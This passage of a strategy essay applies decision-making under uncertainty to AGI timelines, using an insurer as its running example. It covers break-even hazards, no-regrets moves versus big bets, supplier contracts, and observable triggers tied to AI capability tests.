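If AGI would take only a quarter of the income, the asset is worth buying at every hazard in the table. If it would take half, the break-even hazard is about 9%, more than double the figure for a complete loss. The company may therefore gain more from finding out how much of the income AGI would take than from commissioning another AGI forecast. It can start by asking which customers use the asset for desk work, or whether a tenant in another industry would want the building.

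The method still relies on judgements about probability, but it can hide them. Someone who ends the table at 20% rules out a forecast like Paul Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Someone also has to decide what counts as failure, and the same plans can rank differently under different definitions. Testing plans against many futures also tends to favour cautious ones, because a bold plan will nearly always fail in at least one future. A simulation can only vary what its designers thought to include, so if nobody lists a government ban on new models, a plan can survive ten thousand simulated futures and still fail when a ban happens.

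### No-regrets moves, options and big bets

A company makes too many decisions to simulate them all, so it needs a quick way to sort them. *Strategy under uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 1997) divides a company's moves into three kinds. No-regrets moves pay off whatever happens. Options, such as pilot trials or limited joint ventures, secure much of the gain in good futures and limit the loss in bad ones. Big bets, such as major acquisitions, make a lot of money in some futures and lose a lot in others.

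They also separate four levels of uncertainty. At the first, one forecast is good enough to plan on. At the second, a few distinct outcomes are possible, as in 1995, when American long-distance telephone companies were waiting for a law that would open local markets. At the third, the outcome could fall anywhere within a range. At the fourth, planners can't even set the range. AGI seems to belong at the third level for a company that knows which of its tasks are exposed, and at the fourth for one trying to imagine its whole market after AGI. In the 2008 interview, Courtney said that companies had been treating many third- and fourth-level problems as if they belonged to the first two levels. An "AGI 2030" strategy does the same when it bases every investment on one year.

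The three labels are easy to misuse. A move's label depends on which futures the board has considered. Courtney and colleagues list cost reduction among the obvious no-regrets moves, but if the insurer cuts costs by dismissing its claims staff, it will regret that in EY's Constraint future, when it has to stop using AI. A pilot counts as an option only if someone is prepared to end it. The no-regrets label also doesn't account for price, so buying a useful training course at ten times the normal fee would still be a mistake.

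The scheme also gives no rule for dividing a budget between big bets, options and no-regrets moves. It works best as a first sort. After that, a big bet needs a break-even calculation, an option needs an end date, and a supposed no-regrets move needs at least one serious attempt to think of a future in which the company would regret it.

### Steps that depend on the timeline, and steps that don't

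Sarma and colleagues, writing mainly for governments, divide the options more simply. Some investments are worthwhile whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or from a quite different technology. Their main examples are skilled staff and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Other strategies make sense only if a particular timeline is right, and decision-makers should say openly that they depend on it and revisit them as evidence arrives.

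Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, applies a similar test to plans for superintelligence. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events take longer. Few companies could pass the first half of that test for everything they own, but they can find out which commitments fail it.

| Area | Pays under any timeline | Depends on the timeline | Evidence to act on |
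|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training | Short courses in using and checking AI | Training that takes years to pay back | AI's results on the company's own work |
| Long-lived assets | Space that other tenants could use | Specialised buildings and equipment | Break-even hazard |
| Supplier contracts | The right to switch models | Long exclusive or fixed-price deals | Falling prices and changes of leader |
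| Data | Accurate records in a portable format | Software built around one model | Savings with present tools |
| Security | Backups and quick repairs | Early replacement of old systems | Demonstrated ability to attack |

In the Forethought paper on broad timelines, Toby Ord argues that most plans should deliver their benefits before AI transforms the world, because that transformation is likely to disrupt anything that matures later. For training, this favours short courses but doesn't rule out longer ones. Suppose the insurer spends $40,000 training a claims specialist, who for the next five years brings in $15,000 a year more than they cost. At an 8% discount rate, the training breaks even if the chance of AGI arriving is about 14% a year. A director who puts that chance at 10% should therefore reject the ten-year asset but still hire the trainee.

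The insurer may also need people for longer than the formula implies. If AI remains unreliable, somebody has to recognise its bad decisions, and people learn to do that by handling claims themselves. A company that stops hiring trainees in 2027 could be short of experienced checkers in 2032. Hiring a smaller group of trainees every year maintains the supply of checkers at a modest cost.

For a building or a machine, resale value can matter more than the date of AGI. At a 10% hazard, the asset in the first example loses 25 because its income might stop and leave it with no resale value. If the company could sell the asset for about 53 whenever AGI arrived, it would break even. A plain office that could become flats is more likely to sell than a call centre full of custom equipment, though every firm in the district might be selling at the same time.

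A contract with an AI supplier is a bet on which company will lead as well as on when AGI will arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that investing in today's leading AI companies pays best if timelines are short. With more time, a rival may overtake them or a slump may wipe out much of their value. The same reasoning applies to their customers, and the lead is already changing quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on one coding test in November 2026, soon after Google's new models had set the standard, and cost less than the version it replaced.

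If a supplier offers a fixed price of 80 a year for five years when the current price is 100, the company pays 400 in total. Buying one year at a time would cost about 277 if market prices fall by 30% a year, or about 410 if they fall by 10%. The long contract is cheaper only if prices fall by less than about 11% a year. A company worried about a shortage of computing power might accept a worse price for guaranteed access, but it should buy a right to capacity on whatever model is current, since a contract for a named model could leave it paying for an outdated one.

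Data is the easiest case, because the insurer's records project was useful in all four of EY's futures. But other data projects may not be worthwhile. Labelling ten years of old claims to train a custom model is a bet that the next general model won't be able to interpret the claims without labels.

The insurer can't wait until it adopts AI to strengthen its security, because attackers may use models it has never bought. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on abilities that AI has already demonstrated, before they are widely available, and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They add that a new ability may not help attackers much if practical barriers remain. An insurer that runs 30-year-old software puts fewer of these barriers in attackers' way than most. Anthropic offers its specialised security model, Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass a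 verification programme, so the insurer or its security contractor could apply to use it for defence.

### Three triggers

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that makes a company review or change its plan. It lets the insurer put off a decision without forgetting about it. Sarma and colleagues propose two for governments: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that has largely automated more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a late date.

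Both examples show how hard it is to know when a trigger has been met. Hindustan Times reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop, with storage, networking and a login screen. A person would surely have needed many weeks. The first trigger's wording doesn't specify whether one prototype, chosen and announced by the company selling the model, is enough to show that AI can complete such projects in general. A government that had adopted that trigger would have to decide for itself.

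Public test scores are less ambiguous, but the tests eventually become too easy to measure the best models reliably, as METR's did. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. A company that tied its hiring to the coding scores alone would have missed that weakness.

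A test on the company's own work is a better basis. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability. The result may not apply to an insurer, whose routine claims are probably more uniform than research work, but the insurer can run a similar test at little cost.

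The table sets out three triggers for the insurer. The numbers are illustrations.

| Trigger | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | In two quarterly tests running, AI settles 63% of 200 recent claims as well as an experienced handler, for less money including checks | Head of claims | Stop permanent hiring for routine claims and start retraining within 30 days |
| Rivals' costs are falling | A competitor sells similar home cover for 15% less for two quarters, and says that automation is the reason | Finance director | Sign no commitment over three years without a way out, and bring new prices to the board within 60 days |
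| Attackers have a new ability | A government agency or two independent laboratories report that AI can break into software like the insurer's without expert help | Head of security | Disconnect the oldest systems from the internet within 48 hours and repair serious flaws within a week |

The 63% threshold comes from working backward. Suppose the insurer wants its staff to be ready when AI can settle 90% of routine claims, retraining takes nine months, and the score has been rising by three percentage points a month. Retraining then has to start at 90 − 9 × 3 = 63%. If the score begins to rise by five points a month, the threshold should drop to 45%. If the insurer waited until 90% to start retraining, its staff would be ready nine months too late.

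Requiring two passes in a row guards against luck. With 200 claims, a system whose true settlement rate is 60% would reach 63% about one time in five. If the insurer uses fresh claims each time, the chance of it doing so twice in a row is under 5%. Fresh claims also keep the answers out of the models' training data. The head of claims should not mark the tests alone, because a manager whose department would shrink has a reason to mark harshly.

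The second trigger responds to the market and will often come late. A rival may cut its prices temporarily to win customers. It may also automate quietly and keep the extra profit, in which case the trigger won't fire at all. Unlike the first trigger, though, the second does catch a competitor that has reorganised around AI the insurer also has but uses badly.

The third follows the advice to act on demonstrated ability. It requires a report from a government agency or from two laboratories because a single developer may exaggerate what its model can do, though waiting for a second report delays the response. Disconnecting a system for a few days after a false alarm would inconvenience the insurer but not threaten its survival.

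Each trigger also needs a rule for reversing the decision it sets off. If AI's score on the insurer's claims hasn't improved for a year, the head of claims should be able to resume hiring. Without such a rule, the company would respond only to signs of a short timeline.

### When a trigger fires and nothing happens

Sarma and colleagues are wary of treating thresholds as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests designed to last for years, and gained users very quickly. Government policy didn't change dramatically after any of these events. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, people disagree about what crossing it means, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore value indicators mainly as a way to organise regular reassessment.

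Even well-informed readers can differ on when a threshold has been met, as happened with Anthropic's safety policy. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after METR's early November report that, on her reading, AI had already crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic treated the threshold as met only on 10 November. The gap was a few days, but it might have been much longer if a large sum of money had depended on the answer.

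This caution conflicts with Adner and Levinthal's view that companies fail to abandon projects because they leave the criteria loose. The two can be reconciled by considering how hard each action is to undo. The insurer can disconnect an old system or pause hiring automatically, since it can reverse either within weeks. It shouldn't sell a division just because a test score reached 63%. For anything that large, the trigger should require the insurer to decide by a fixed date, but not determine what it decides.

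A company has an advantage over a government because its board can agree on a response in advance and carry it out without a legislature. But companies, like governments, are tempted to explain the signal away. Courtney and colleagues advise companies to re-examine their options whenever an important uncertainty clears up, and at least every six months. Sarma and colleagues think even annual government assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s. Quarterly tests would suit the insurer. If the head of claims hadn't brought a proposal to the board within 30 days of the second test, the hiring pause would start by default.
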